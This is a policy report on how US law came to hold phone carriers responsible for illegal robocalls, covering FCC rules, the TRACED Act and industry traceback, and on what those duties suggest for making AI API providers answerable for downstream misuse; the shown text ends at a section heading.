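# Lessons from phone carrier liability for making AI API providers responsible for misuse

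## How do phone calls and AI requests travel, and who could stop a bad one?

Phone carrier liability here means the responsibility that US law places on telephone companies for illegal calls that other people make over their networks. The main targets are robocalls, which are calls that a machine dials in bulk or that play an artificial or prerecorded voice. Many illegal callers also use spoofing, which shows the recipient a number other than the one the call comes from. Spoofing is illegal when the caller means to defraud or harm. Because illegal callers are hard to find and often work from abroad, Congress and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone companies, have placed duties on the companies that carry the calls. The TRACED Act, passed in late 2019, and FCC rules require carriers to help trace suspicious calls, sign caller ID information, vet their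 customers and keep out other carriers that serve illegal callers.

Companies that sell AI models have a similar problem. Businesses often use AI through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. An API provider sells this kind of access to a model it runs, whether or not it developed the model. Some of its customers, or their own customers, may use the model in harmful or illegal ways, which this report calls "downstream misuse". Whether telephone-style duties would suit API providers depends first on how similar the two supply chains are.

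### The path of a phone call

A scammer who wants to call people in Ohio and pose as their bank's fraud team needs a phone company, called the originating provider, to put the calls on the network. That company usually has no direct connection to every other network in the country, so it passes each call to an intermediate provider, which may pass it to another. The last company in the path, the terminating provider, rings the victim's phone. According to *For Providers*, a guide from USTelecom, the trade association that runs the official tracing of illegal calls, a call usually passes through four or more companies, and sometimes nine or ten.

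If the scammer works from abroad, the call enters the US through a gateway provider, a type of intermediate provider. This is the US company that takes the call from a foreign carrier and sends it on to another US company. The FCC (2022) called gateway providers' networks the key entry point for robocalls from other countries.

No company sees the whole path. Joshua Bercu, who heads the Industry Traceback Group, which traces calls for USTelecom, told a House subcommittee that each provider knows only who sent it the call (*Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu*, 2025). The originating provider knows most about the source. It has the customer's account, payment method and calling pattern, and it attaches a signature to the caller ID that includes a grade for how well it knows that customer. An intermediate provider sees the two phone numbers, the signature if it is still attached, and the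 company that handed over the call. The terminating provider sees much the same, but the victim is its subscriber, so it may be the first to hear a complaint. Providers don't ordinarily listen to the conversation, so they have to judge from outward signs, such as thousands of very short calls from one account.

A reseller buys phone service and sells it on under its own accounts, often without owning any network equipment. If a scammer buys from a reseller, the originating provider's customer is the reseller, and the originating provider may never learn the scammer's name. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of rules the agency proposed in May 2026, would define these roles. "Origination" would mean the technical act of placing a customer's call on the network with the provider's own facilities. The reseller that deals directly with the caller would be an "initiating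 provider". A "customer" would be whoever buys the service, and an "end user" would be whoever ultimately uses it. A company's role would depend on the call, since it may originate some calls and only relay others.

These definitions address real confusion. The FCC says some wholesalers may think of themselves as intermediate providers when they are originating their resellers' calls. Numeracle, a caller-identity company, described to the agency a firm that sells software to medical offices, adds a feature that calls patients with appointment reminders, and probably does not think of itself as a phone company.

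Several companies could stop the Ohio calls, some more precisely than others. The originating provider can close the scammer's account or press the reseller to do it. Bercu testified that most completed traces lead the originating provider to act, for instance by dropping the customer responsible. An intermediate or gateway provider can refuse calls from the company that sends it the scam calls, but this also blocks that company's honest callers. The terminating provider can block a call or label it as suspicious, but it has the least information about who placed it.

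Working through carriers is also practical because there are far fewer carriers than phone connections. The FCC counted 471 million retail voice connections in the United States in June 2024. In April 2026, its register of carriers, the Robocall Mitigation Database, held 10,872 filings.

### The path of an AI request

Now suppose the same scammer wants an AI model to write the call scripts. The scammer signs up for a writing application whose maker has no model of its own, and types a request. The application adds its own instructions, attaches the key that identifies its account, and sends the whole text to an API provider. The provider's computers run the model on that text and return an answer, which the application shows to the scammer.

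Other businesses may stand in between. A reseller of model access, like a phone reseller, buys in bulk and sells through its own accounts, so the API provider may see one customer where there are thousands. A cloud platform, which rents out computing power, may offer models from several developers. If the platform runs a model on its own machines, it is the API provider for that request, and the model's developer may never see the request. If it only forwards requests under its own account, it is a reseller.

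The application's maker knows the scammer's login and everything the scammer typed. The API provider knows the application maker's account, payment details and timing of requests, but nothing about the scammer's identity unless the application passes on identifying information. The provider does receive the text of each request, because the model needs it to respond. How long the provider keeps that text, and whether a person or an automated system reviews it, depends on contracts and policy.

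Several parties can also intervene in an AI request. The application or the reseller can shut out the user. The API provider can refuse a single request, filter the answer, or close the account. The developer can train the model to decline certain requests wherever it runs, although that protection may not last. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to refuse advice on acquiring chemical weapons. A later developer could override those refusals through fine-tuning (further training on new data) or scaffolding (software built around a model to extend what it can do). Knowledge is split in this chain too. According to the paper, whoever modifies a model may know too little about it to judge the risk, while the original developer cannot foresee every modification. And if someone downloads an open-weight model (one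 whose parameters are public) and runs it at home, no API provider is involved.

### Two opposite meanings of "upstream"

The word "upstream" can confuse readers who follow both industries. In telephony it means nearer the caller. The FCC proposes to write that meaning into its rules because one industry group had described wholesalers as upstream of the resellers they supply. The group was referring to the sale of the service, which runs from wholesaler to reseller, while the FCC's definition follows the call, which runs the other way.

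Writers on AI use "upstream" and "downstream" to follow the direction of sale. Williams and colleagues call the developer that builds the original model "upstream" and those who modify it "downstream." A scammer is therefore upstream of a carrier but downstream of an AI company. Below, "upstream provider" always means a phone company nearer the caller, and "developer" means a company that builds models. "Downstream misuse" keeps its AI sense but covers more than Williams and colleagues do, because they leave out businesses that use a model without changing it, such as the one behind the scammer's writing tool.

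### The API provider's nearest relative

Among the companies in a call's path, the API provider most resembles the originating provider. Both sell access to the possible wrongdoer, either directly or through a reseller. Both also run the equipment that handles the calls or requests, so they can end a customer's contract and block that customer's access. The maker of the writing tool corresponds to the phone reseller, and it may be surprised, as the medical software firm was, to be considered part of a regulated chain.

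The comparison between phone calls and AI requests has limits. When an originating provider lets a bad call through, other carriers may still catch it, including the victim's own phone company, the terminating provider. An AI answer goes back to the person who asked for it. Any harm comes later and by another route, perhaps an email or a phone call, and the victim will seldom know that a model was involved, let alone which one. Because the AI chain has no terminating provider, there is no natural place for complaints to collect.

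An API provider can read the text of a request, while a carrier sees only the pattern of calls. This advantage is easy to overrate, because a bank's fraud team also needs scripts for calling customers about suspicious payments, and its request might look almost the same as a scammer's.

### Three things that "liability" can mean

People who say that carriers are liable for robocalls may have any of three arrangements in mind, and they work quite differently.

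FCC rules require an originating provider to know who its customers are and to take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep them from placing illegal calls. The FCC can fine a provider that neglects this duty without waiting for a victim to sue.

Civil liability lets victims sue for compensation. *Individuals as Gatekeepers Against Data Misuse* (Hu, 2021) treats compensation as a secondary purpose of holding third parties liable, useful where victims can get nothing from the wrongdoer. Whether a third party is liable depends heavily on the standard of fault. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) recounts two early American cases about defamatory posts by subscribers to online services. In 1991, a court treated CompuServe like a bookseller, responsible only if it knew or had reason to know what the material was. Four years later, another court held Prodigy to the stricter standard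 of a publisher because it had undertaken to screen users' posts. The rulings exposed the company that tried to police its service to more liability than the one that did not, and in 1996 Congress overrode the Prodigy ruling by statute.

The third arrangement is exclusion from the market. US carriers may accept calls only from companies with a filing in the Robocall Mitigation Database. If the FCC removes a company, other carriers must stop taking its calls, which, as Bercu put it, means "cutting them off from the phone network". No court has to set damages, and a company that can't pay a fine still loses its business. The sanction depends on all the other carriers checking the database.

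A government can adopt any one of these without the others. Williams and colleagues, for example, list newly regulating those who modify AI models and clarifying existing tort law (the law of civil wrongs) as alternative policies.

### Kraakman's four conditions

The usual starting point for deciding when to make one private party police another is *Gatekeepers*, an article by the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986). Kraakman wrote about people such as the accountants and lawyers of fraudulent companies. He defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers, and he described such parties as "de facto cops on the beat". Forty years later, the FCC used nearly the same phrase for phone companies.

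Kraakman did not think that every party able to help should have to. As Zittrain quotes him, he set four conditions:

1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties cannot deter the people who commit it. Hu lists the common reasons: nobody can identify or locate the wrongdoers, they have few assets, or they live in a country that will not extradite them.
2. Private incentives to keep the gate are missing or too weak. Where a business already loses enough by serving wrongdoers, a legal duty adds cost and little else.
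3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever else the market offers. A strict gatekeeper achieves little if the wrongdoer can go to one who, in Hu's words, is "less vigilant or more corruptible".
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties, since a gatekeeper facing penalties may treat honest clients with suspicion or turn some away. Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, focused on this harm, weighing the incentives that liability gives gatekeepers against the damage it may do in the markets they serve. Later sections use the four conditions and this potential harm as tests for carriers and API providers.

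Gatekeepers' legal duties can also vary a good deal. Kraakman, in Zittrain's account, distinguished whistleblowers, who alert the authorities, from bouncers, who refuse to deal with people who fail some simple test, and chaperones, who watch and influence a client over a long relationship. A whistleblower's duties can be quite light. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a proposal, modelled on money-laundering rules, under which gatekeepers would only have to report clients they suspected. A chaperone has to understand the client's business, which is feasible for an accountant with a few dozen clients but much harder for a company with a hundred thousand accounts.

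## When did phone carriers become answerable for other people's calls?

US telephone law originally treated a phone company as a common carrier, a business that must serve everyone who asks and is not responsible for what they say. CallFire, which sends calls and texts in bulk for other businesses, claimed this status in federal court. JD Supra, a legal publisher, reports that the judge considered whether the company offered its service to all potential users alike and whether those users sent messages "of their own design and choosing". A company that doesn't pick its customers or write their messages can fairly claim that the messages are not its own.

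The same principle limited what a carrier could do about a bad caller. The Communications Act, as printed in the U.S. Code (2011), requires a carrier's practices to be "just and reasonable". The FCC relied on that clause, and on the Act's ban on discrimination, when it prohibited carriers from blocking calls. A carrier that suspected the Ohio scammer therefore took far more legal risk by refusing the calls than by connecting them. Holding a company responsible for calls it was not allowed to refuse would have been odd, so any change to the immunity also had to deal with the ban on blocking.

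### Cutting off a line on police notice

Congress made an early exception for gambling in 1961. If a law enforcement agency notifies a carrier in writing that someone is using, or will use, its facilities for illegal gambling information, section 1084(d) of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2011) requires the carrier to give the subscriber reasonable notice and then cut off the service. The carrier faces "no damages, penalty or forfeiture, civil or criminal" for obeying.

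This leaves the carrier with almost nothing to decide. The agency determines that the use is illegal, and a subscriber who disagrees can ask a court to keep or restore the line. The carrier has no duty under the paragraph to look for gamblers itself. The arrangement was still contentious at first. In *Telephone News System, Inc. v. Illinois Bell Telephone Co* (1963), the constitutional objections were substantial enough to go before a three-judge panel. Congress amended other parts of section 1084 in 1988, 1990 and 1994 but did not change this paragraph.

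### High involvement or actual notice

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) restricts automated calls, prerecorded messages and junk faxes, and lets recipients sue. The FCC's 1992 rules under the Act exempted carriers from liability for junk faxes their customers sent, unless the carrier failed to act despite "a high degree of involvement" in the illegal use or "actual notice" of it. According to Law360's *How 'Common Carrier' Defense Applies To TCPA Class Actions* (2015), the wording goes back to a 1987 FCC ruling on common carriers and obscene material.

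Courts later applied this test to cases that didn't involve faxes. CallFire won under it without a trial because the judge found neither a high degree of involvement in the unlawful messages nor actual notice of them.

The 1992 test is broader than section 1084(d) because the notice need not come from the police and may concern any illegal use. But a carrier that examines its traffic is more likely to acquire actual notice than one that never does, so it runs a greater risk of liability, as in the CompuServe and Prodigy rulings.

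### When a platform counts as the caller

By 2015 many businesses were sending calls and texts through apps and online platforms, and the FCC had to say who "makes" a call under the TCPA. It ruled that year that a person makes a call by taking the steps needed to physically place it, or by being "so involved in the placing of a specific telephone call" that the law should treat that person as having initiated it. The FCC considers all the circumstances when deciding this, and the ruling applied that approach to three apps.

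YouMail sent automatic text replies to people who left voicemail for its users. The users decided whether to reply, to whom, and with what message, so YouMail was not the maker of the texts. Glide, a video messaging app, allegedly sent invitations to everyone in a user's address book unless the user opted out. On those facts, Glide was the maker. TextMe wrote the invitations it sent, but it sent them only after a user had tapped an invitation button, chosen the recipients and pressed another button to send. The FCC found that the user's choices outweighed TextMe's control of the wording.

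The ruling also listed factors more relevant to phone companies, including whether a company willfully enables fraudulent spoofing and whether a platform has knowingly let clients use it for unlawful purposes. Knowledge is a factor, but no particular kind is necessary or sufficient.

The FCC applied the test in 2017 in *Dialing Services, LLC*, fining a robocall platform $2.88 million. According to the law firm Kelley Drye, this was the first time the agency had held a company liable for enabling other people's robocall campaigns. The case against the company was fairly strong. NPSTC's *FCC Fines Robocalling Platform $2.88 M* reports that FCC chairman Ajit Pai said the company offered a spoofing function and helped customers word their messages to hide their purpose. Commissioner Michael O'Rielly dissented, partly because he expected the decision to affect other technology platforms.

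Ordinary carriers, which connect calls but do not help compose them, are harder to fit under this test. In *Mey v. All Access Telecom* (2021), a West Virginia woman sued several of them over spoofed robocalls. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), she alleged that each carrier knew about the robocalls, knew that the callers were displaying invalid numbers, and could easily have used call volumes to spot and block the calls. The court held that these allegations, if true, could satisfy the 2015 test, and relied on them to reject the carriers' common carrier defence under the 1992 test.

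*Mey* is weaker authority than it may seem, because the court was only deciding whether the case could go ahead and had to assume the allegations were true. TCPAWorld's *Stunning Decision from West Virginia* (2021) called some of the allegations conclusory, and noted that the court itself admitted the 2015 test gives no "easy answers in close cases". The FCC's tests have also lost some force since 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that district courts need not follow the agency's readings of the TCPA.

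### Substantial assistance

The Federal Trade Commission's Telemarketing Sales Rule can also make a company liable for helping illegal callers. A company breaks the rule if it gives a telemarketer "substantial assistance or support" and "knows or consciously avoids knowing" that the telemarketer is violating specified parts of the rule. A carrier that suspects what a customer is doing and chooses not to find out can therefore be liable. This gives carriers less reason to stay ignorant than they had under the actual notice test.

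In May 2023, attorneys general from 48 states and the District of Columbia sued Avid Telecom, an internet phone company, partly under this rule. They alleged that the Industry Traceback Group had sent the company more than 300 notices about suspected illegal calls, and that the company continued anyway. Each notice is potential evidence that the company knew about the calls or deliberately avoided finding out.

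In *United States v. Palumbo* (2020), the Justice Department used fraud law against a similar kind of company. It sued an Arizona couple whose businesses carried calls from foreign fraudsters. The statute it used lets the government ask a court to halt continuing fraud. The department cited repeated warnings to the couple, and a federal court in Brooklyn ordered them to stop while the case went on.

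Both cases depended on a long record of warnings. Until such a record exists, a carrier can often plausibly deny knowing about illegal calls, and an illegal caller can place millions of them in a few days. When liability depends on what a carrier knew, the government also has to prove that knowledge separately for each company it sues.

### From permission to duty

The FCC first relaxed the ban on blocking. In 2017 it let carriers block certain categories of calls that were highly likely to be illegal, without asking the subscriber. In 2019 it let them block calls that their analytics identified as unwanted, as long as subscribers could opt out. In July 2020 it added safe harbours that protected carriers from liability under the Communications Act and FCC rules for some mistaken blocking. One covered carriers that blocked all calls from another company that had ignored an FCC warning about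 illegal traffic.

Warnings alone could be quite effective. In April and May 2020 the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission wrote to six gateway providers about COVID-19 scams from abroad, warning that the FCC would let other carriers block all their calls. According to the FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2020), all six confirmed within 48 hours that they had stopped the traffic, so they evidently could have stopped it earlier.

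In December 2019, Congress passed the TRACED Act, which required the FCC to mandate caller ID authentication, register a private group to trace calls, create safe harbours for blocking, and give callers a way to correct blocking errors. These measures made it easier to find the source of a bad call and reduced the legal risk to carriers of blocking one.

The general duty to prevent illegal calls came from the FCC's December 2020 order. The agency presented the order as a further step in carrying out the TRACED Act, but it based this duty on older powers. One was the "just and reasonable" clause, which it had already used to ban blocking calls. Because many internet phone companies may not be common carriers, the FCC also relied on its control of telephone numbers and on a statute against fraudulent spoofing. It argued that rules covering only common carriers would have left internet calling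 "a safe haven for bad actors".

The order gave carriers three duties. Every carrier had to answer traceback requests about where it got a suspicious call, and act when the FCC notified it in writing of illegal traffic. Originating providers also had to keep new and renewing customers from placing illegal calls. The traceback and prevention duties applied from May 6, 2021, according to JSI's *New Rules Require Carriers to Better Police Their Networks Against Illegal Calls* (2021).

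The duty to act on notice resembles the 1961 gambling law but requires more. The carrier must investigate, and it may conclude that the calls are legal only if it has a reasonable basis. A contract clause forbidding illegal calls is not enough. If a telemarketer says people agreed to receive prerecorded sales calls, the carrier needs documents showing that they did. Only a notice from the FCC triggers this duty. The agency declined to give the same power to the industry's tracing group, reasoning that more senders would mean duplicate notices and that carriers might use the power against competitors.

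The prevention duty does not depend on notice, and parts of the industry objected to it. NCTA, the cable companies' association, pointed out that the vast majority of subscribers use their phones lawfully. AT&T and others feared being held liable despite their best efforts. The FCC replied that a carrier must still guard against the minority who break the law. But it did "not expect perfection", since clever callers may escape detection for a time. A carrier complies if it takes steps against illegal callers and does not originate "a significant amount of illegal traffic". The FCC added that it expects the amount it considers significant to fall as detection improves, so measures that are enough one year may not be enough later.

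### Along the call path

The 2020 prevention duty had a gap. If the Ohio scammer used a foreign phone company, no US carrier had the scammer as a customer. In May 2022 the FCC closed much of this gap by making gateway providers responsible. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Imposes Robocall Obligations on Gateway Providers* (2022) lists their new duties, which were to sign calls, file in the Robocall Mitigation Database, answer traceback requests within 24 hours, block illegal traffic on FCC notice, and check the companies whose calls they accepted (the "know your upstream provider" rule, or KYUP).

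A year later, the FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls, Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2023) extended most of these duties to the other carriers in a call's path. Since January 2024, the 24-hour limit and KYUP have applied to every carrier. After an FCC notice, the first US company in the path, whether originating or gateway provider, must block the calls. Any other intermediate provider, or the victim's own phone company, must tell the FCC who sent it the calls and, if it can, take lawful steps against those calls.

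The provider must block "substantially similar" calls as well as those in the notice. The FCC observed that otherwise the order might block nothing, because the calls it identifies have already taken place. An originating provider may close the customer's account instead, but it must also ensure that the customer does not return under another name. As in 1961, a carrier that obeys gets some protection. Here, it is not liable under the Communications Act or FCC rules if it accidentally blocks lawful calls while following its approved plan.

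If a carrier does not comply, the FCC can order the companies next to it in the call path to refuse all its calls, but only after giving the carrier at least 14 days to answer the original notice and at least 14 more to answer a preliminary finding. In 2025 the FCC added a requirement that all US carriers in the path block calls that display numbers on a reasonable "do-not-originate" list, meaning numbers that should never appear as the source of a call.

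### The two rules in force

The customer rule, commonly called "know your customer" or KYC, requires an originating provider to take "affirmative, effective measures to prevent new and renewing customers" from placing illegal calls over its network, "including knowing its customers and exercising due diligence" to keep its services from being a source of illegal traffic (47 CFR § 64.1200(n)(4), as the FCC quoted it in May 2026).

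The know-your-upstream-provider (KYUP) rule in paragraph (n)(5) requires every carrier to take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that no company, foreign or domestic, "from which it directly receives traffic" is using the carrier to "carry or process a high volume of illegal traffic" onto the US network.

A carrier can break either rule without knowing about any particular illegal call. KYC is worded more strictly. It is aimed at illegal calls in general, while KYUP concerns a high volume of them, and the word "affirmative" in KYC implies that the carrier must act before anyone complains. The difference reflects the fact that an originating provider can check a customer before opening an account, while an intermediate provider cannot. The FCC still said that an intermediate provider must not "intentionally or negligently ignore red flags" about the company sending it calls.

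KYUP is broader than KYC in one respect. It covers every company that sends calls directly to a carrier, however old the contract, while KYC covers only new and renewing customers. The FCC kept that limit on KYC because contracts already in force are hard to change, and it expects the limit to matter less as those contracts come up for renewal.

The word "reasonable" gives carriers less discretion than it seems to. If a carrier transmits a high volume of illegal traffic that comes mainly from one or more particular companies, the FCC considers the carrier's steps ineffective, and the carrier must change them. Under both rules, a carrier's results count, however diligent its procedures look.

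The FCC nevertheless refused in 2023 to make originating providers strictly liable for a customer's illegal calls, regardless of the precautions they took. It expected many carriers to respond by blocking large amounts of lawful traffic, the harm to honest clients that Kraakman and Hamdani worried about. It also refused a request to treat any carrier with a KYC procedure as compliant, because the industry had no accepted minimum for such a procedure. And it would not write a detailed list of steps, because illegal callers could use it as a "playbook".

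Carriers therefore cannot be sure in advance that they have done enough. A small company may check every new customer's documents and still learn from a traceback that its checks were not "effective". The FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026) acknowledges a gap between the general rule and rigorous checks, and seeks comment on specific identity requirements.

The table below orders the standards roughly by how much a carrier has to find out for itself. The older standards remained when the FCC adopted the newer ones, so a carrier may face several at once.

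| Standard | What the carrier must know | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Written police notice about gambling (section 1084(d), 1961) | Only what the notice tells it | Cut off the service after notifying the subscriber |
| High involvement or actual notice (FCC, 1992) | That a customer is using the service illegally, unless it is already highly involved | Take steps to prevent the illegal use |
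| So involved that it made the call (FCC, 2015) | Nothing fixed; knowingly allowing unlawful use counts against it | Meet the caller's own obligations, such as getting consent |
| Substantial assistance (Telemarketing Sales Rule) | That the telemarketer is breaking the rule, or enough that it is consciously avoiding the truth | Stop helping |
| FCC notice of illegal traffic (2020, expanded 2022 and 2023) | What the notice identifies, and where those calls came from | Investigate and report; block these and similar calls if it is the first US carrier in the path |
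| KYUP (2022, all carriers since 2024) | Which companies send it calls, and any warning signs about their traffic | Take "reasonable and effective steps" against a high volume of illegal calls |
| KYC (2020) | Who its customers are, before any illegal call or complaint | Take "affirmative, effective measures" to prevent illegal calls |

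## How does traceback find the company that let a call in?

Traceback connects a call to a particular company by starting at the victim's phone and asking each company in the path who handed it the call. A false caller ID can't provide that connection. Most of carriers' duties depend on making the connection, because without it the FCC has no one to notify about illegal traffic, and a carrier can say that it never knew.

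Investigators used to need a separate subpoena for each company. USTelecom quotes the FCC as telling Congress in 2020 that one trace took less than 24 hours, when it would otherwise have taken at least four subpoenas and two to three months.

### Who runs the traces

USTelecom's Industry Traceback Group (ITG), whose members are telephone, wireless, cable and internet phone companies, began as a voluntary effort. The FCC made it the official tracing group under the TRACED Act in July 2020 and has kept it in that role since. Other groups may apply each year, but none did in 2024, according to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025), or in 2025, according to the law firm Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance* (2025). Bercu has asked Congress to lengthen the group's term to five years and protect it from nuisance lawsuits.

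The FCC oversees the ITG partly by publishing its results. The FCC's *Enforcement Bureau Requests Information on the Status of Private-Led Traceback Efforts* (2026) explains that the agency must report to Congress every year which carriers took part in traces, which refused, and what reasons they gave. The ITG cannot fine or disconnect anyone, but it refers cases to agencies that can, including the FCC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general.

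### Choosing a call to trace

Suppose the Ohio scammer, posing as a bank's fraud team, leaves a recorded message on someone's voicemail. The ITG could learn of it in several ways. The victim's phone company might report it. If the victim uses YouMail and flags the message, YouMail sends the ITG the recording and the call details. The bank could ask for a trace because the scammer is using its name, though the ITG may charge a fee. Police and regulators also refer calls, and their referrals led to more than 800 of the ITG's 5,014 US traces in 2024.

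Anyone requesting a trace must supply the calling number, the called number, the date and time, and a description of what happened. The FCC gives three conditions for opening a trace. The source must be credible and verifiable, ITG staff must judge the traffic to be fraudulent, abusive or unlawful, and the case must justify using the group's resources. The last condition leaves the staff a good deal of discretion.

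### One question at each hop

The ITG opens a case in its online portal and, as the software company TransNexus' *Robocall traceback in the U.S* describes, emails the first provider a link to it. The rest of the trace goes as follows:

1. The victim's phone company finds the call in its records and enters the name of the company that delivered it.
2. The portal puts the same question to that company, which finds the call in its own records and names the company before it.
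3. Each further company does the same, until the trace reaches the originating provider or a company that does not answer.
4. The originating provider gives information about the caller. It must then either explain why it thinks the calls were legal or say what it has done about them.

Each step from one company to the next is a "hop". The Industry Traceback Group's *U.S.–ASEAN Regional Traceback Workshop* (2026), which presents the method to Southeast Asian governments, words the question asked at every hop as "Who handed this call to you?" An intermediate provider can answer without handing over recordings or billing records, but it needs legal permission to share the routing information. The group says countries most often miss this element when they plan such a system. A signed caller ID can lead directly to the source if the company that signed the call also originated it.

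Each company has 24 hours to respond, so a trace through five companies could take five days even if they all meet the deadline. Bercu testified that traces now take hours or days. In one case, West Virginia police didn't know which phone company to contact about an anonymous threat against a rural high school. The ITG found the originating provider within hours, which helped the police establish that the call wasn't local and clear the school.

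Other cases start more slowly. The FCC's *In the Matter of Advantage Investors llc* (2026) lists requests that several companies ignored, with the time of each call and the time the company was asked about it. Some requests arrived less than a day after the call, but one arrived 20 days after it.

### Why the rules punish silence

A trace fails if any company in the path fails to answer. Suppose the Ohio call passed through five companies, each with a 95% chance of answering, independently of the others. The chance that all five answer is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so nearly a quarter of traces would fail. With ten companies, the chance that all answer falls to about 60%. To complete 95% of five-company traces, each company would have to answer about 99% of the time.

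Carriers' responses are unlikely to be independent. TransNexus' *Industry Traceback Group analyzes robocall tracebacks* summarises six months of the group's data from 2021 and 2022. When a trace reached a company that didn't respond, the companies that did respond had been slower than usual, possibly because uncooperative carriers tend to share routes. A scammer can also look for such a route, and one carrier that never answers reduces the chance of a successful trace from 77% to zero, however reliably the other four respond.

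A carrier that makes money from a scammer has a reason to ignore traceback requests. If it answers, it may lose the customer and will have a warning on its record that a prosecutor can use later. FCC rules therefore make failure to answer an offence in itself. The agency only has to show that the carrier received requests and did not respond, so it doesn't matter what the carrier knew about the calls.

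A company that doesn't respond to a traceback request can still be identified, because the company that received the call from it has already named it. According to a letter that the FCC published, the ITG automatically warns the receiving company both before and after the request times out. Since October 2022, the ITG's portal has also shown participating carriers which companies repeatedly fail to respond. A carrier that keeps accepting calls from one of those companies will find it hard to argue that it took "reasonable and effective steps" under the KYUP rule.

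### What the traces found

The Industry Traceback Group's *Status of Private-Led Traceback Efforts of Suspected Unlawful Robocalls* (2025) gives these figures:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of suspected illegal robocalls | 3,737 | 3,606 |
| Traces of targeted live scam calls | 607 | 1,408 |
| Average hops per trace | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Companies identified | 699 | 714 |
| Companies identified for the first time | 270 | 275 |
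| Companies that ignored three or more requests | 94 | 77 |
| Completed traces after which the caller was warned or cut off | 84% | 69% |

Shorter paths should make traces easier to complete. If each company had a 95% chance of responding, an invented figure, cutting the path from 5.9 hops to 4.9 would raise the chance of a complete trace from about 74% to 78%. Fewer companies also persistently ignored requests, about 11% of those identified, though that count excludes companies that ignored only two.

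The fall from 84% to 69% is harder to interpret. *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* (Rupy, 2026) quotes an ITG review that put the share at nearly 70% in 2022, so 2023 may have been an unusual year. Rupy is a lawyer who helped to develop the group. The measure is also fairly generous, because it counts warnings as well as disconnections and leaves out traces that never reached the originating provider. If 77% of traces were completed and 69% of those led to action, about 53% of all traces would end with a caller warned or cut off.

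The ITG filed its submission for 2025 on May 1, 2026, the FCC's deadline. The case numbers in the FCC order that lists the ignored requests indirectly indicate how many traces the group opened that year. If the numbers run in sequence, the group opened about 4,400 traces between late February and early December 2024, and about 8,000 in the next seven months. By 2026 the ITG put its total at roughly 40,000.

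### How carriers evade a trace

As answering became compulsory, some companies responded without revealing anything useful. The ITG reported in 2025 that more carriers were claiming they could not find the call on their networks. Outsiders can't easily disprove this because each company searches its own records. The group now refers some cases for enforcement. It also places responsibility on the company that named the uncooperative carrier, since that company at least knows whose calls it was accepting.

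The ITG repeatedly found other companies posing as legitimate carriers, sometimes by registering a web domain that resembled the real one. It thinks they did this to get past other carriers' KYUP checks. These impostors were especially common in traces of calls that imitated government agencies, utilities and banks. In its review of 2025 traces for FCC staff, the ITG also reported stolen identities in the Robocall Mitigation Database, according to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*. A listing in the database is therefore weak proof of a company's identity.

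Originating providers may also say that criminals hacked a customer's account or phone system and placed the calls from there. They said this in about 7% of completed traces in 2024. Some of these claims are probably true. Rupy's testimony describes fraudsters breaking into the internal phone systems of ordinary businesses, which makes the fraudulent calls look like normal office traffic. But a dishonest carrier can also make this claim to present the customer as a victim and justify keeping the account.

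The cheapest way to evade traceback is to start a new internet phone company, which needs little more than rented servers, a website for sign-ups and a virtual office. Bercu described networks of shell companies that send illegal calls, disappear when someone detects them, and come back under another name. Nearly four in ten of the companies that the ITG identified in 2024 were new to it, and in 2025 it found 30 or more new companies a month on average through its traces. Some are no doubt honest businesses with one bad customer. But a company that exists for only a few months can hardly build up a long record of warnings like the one against Avid Telecom.

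SIM boxes avoid internet phone companies. They place calls through many mobile SIM cards, so the mobile carrier sees what look like thousands of separate subscribers. The ITG traced 800 calls to suspected SIM boxes in 2024, but it cautions that this number reflects its decision to look for them, not how common they are.

### Eight companies cut off

On November 13, 2026, the FCC removed eight companies from the Robocall Mitigation Database for failing to answer multiple traceback requests (Keith, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*, 2026). Other carriers had two days to stop accepting their calls. The companies were Advantage Investors, Sunstreamnetwork, Quantum Link VOIP, Summit Industries, Scissortail Communications, Globe Tech Solutions, Alpha Stream and MMN Tech.

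To be in the database, a carrier must commit to answering traceback requests, and since February 2024 it has had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that it will do so within 24 hours. The FCC treated the companies' failure to answer requests as evidence that their filings were deficient, and this was the legal basis for removing them. A company removed on this ground may file again only if two FCC bureaus agree.

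The process was slow. Advantage Investors ignored at least 12 requests in just over a week in February and March 2024. The Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force (2025), a group of state attorneys general, warned the company in August 2025. The FCC warned it that September and gave it 14 days to fix the problem, but did not issue a formal order until August 2026. The order gave the company and eight others 14 more days. Eight of the nine lost their places in the database in November, more than two and a half years after Advantage Investors ignored its first request. A company set up to send illegal calls for a few months would have little to fear from a penalty this late.

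The FCC had used the same power before. In September 2025, its *In the Matter of BPO VOIP* (2025) dealt with twelve other companies, and the FCC (2025) later removed companies that had neither corrected their filings nor explained themselves. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Cuts SK Teleco’s Access to U.S. Voice Networks* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the FCC cut off SK Teleco, a Montana company to which the ITG had traced calls impersonating Walmart. The ITG says SK Teleco ignored 16 requests and describes the case as the first shutdown driven by the 24-hour rule, though that description is hard to reconcile with the 2025 removals.

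Warnings can work faster than removal. The Arizona Attorney General reports that after the states' task force wrote to 37 companies, 19 stopped appearing in traces and at least four closed high-risk customer accounts. The FCC removed 13 of the companies from the database. The 19 may have stopped carrying illegal calls, but such companies can easily change their names, so some may have continued under new ones.

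### From a company to a criminal

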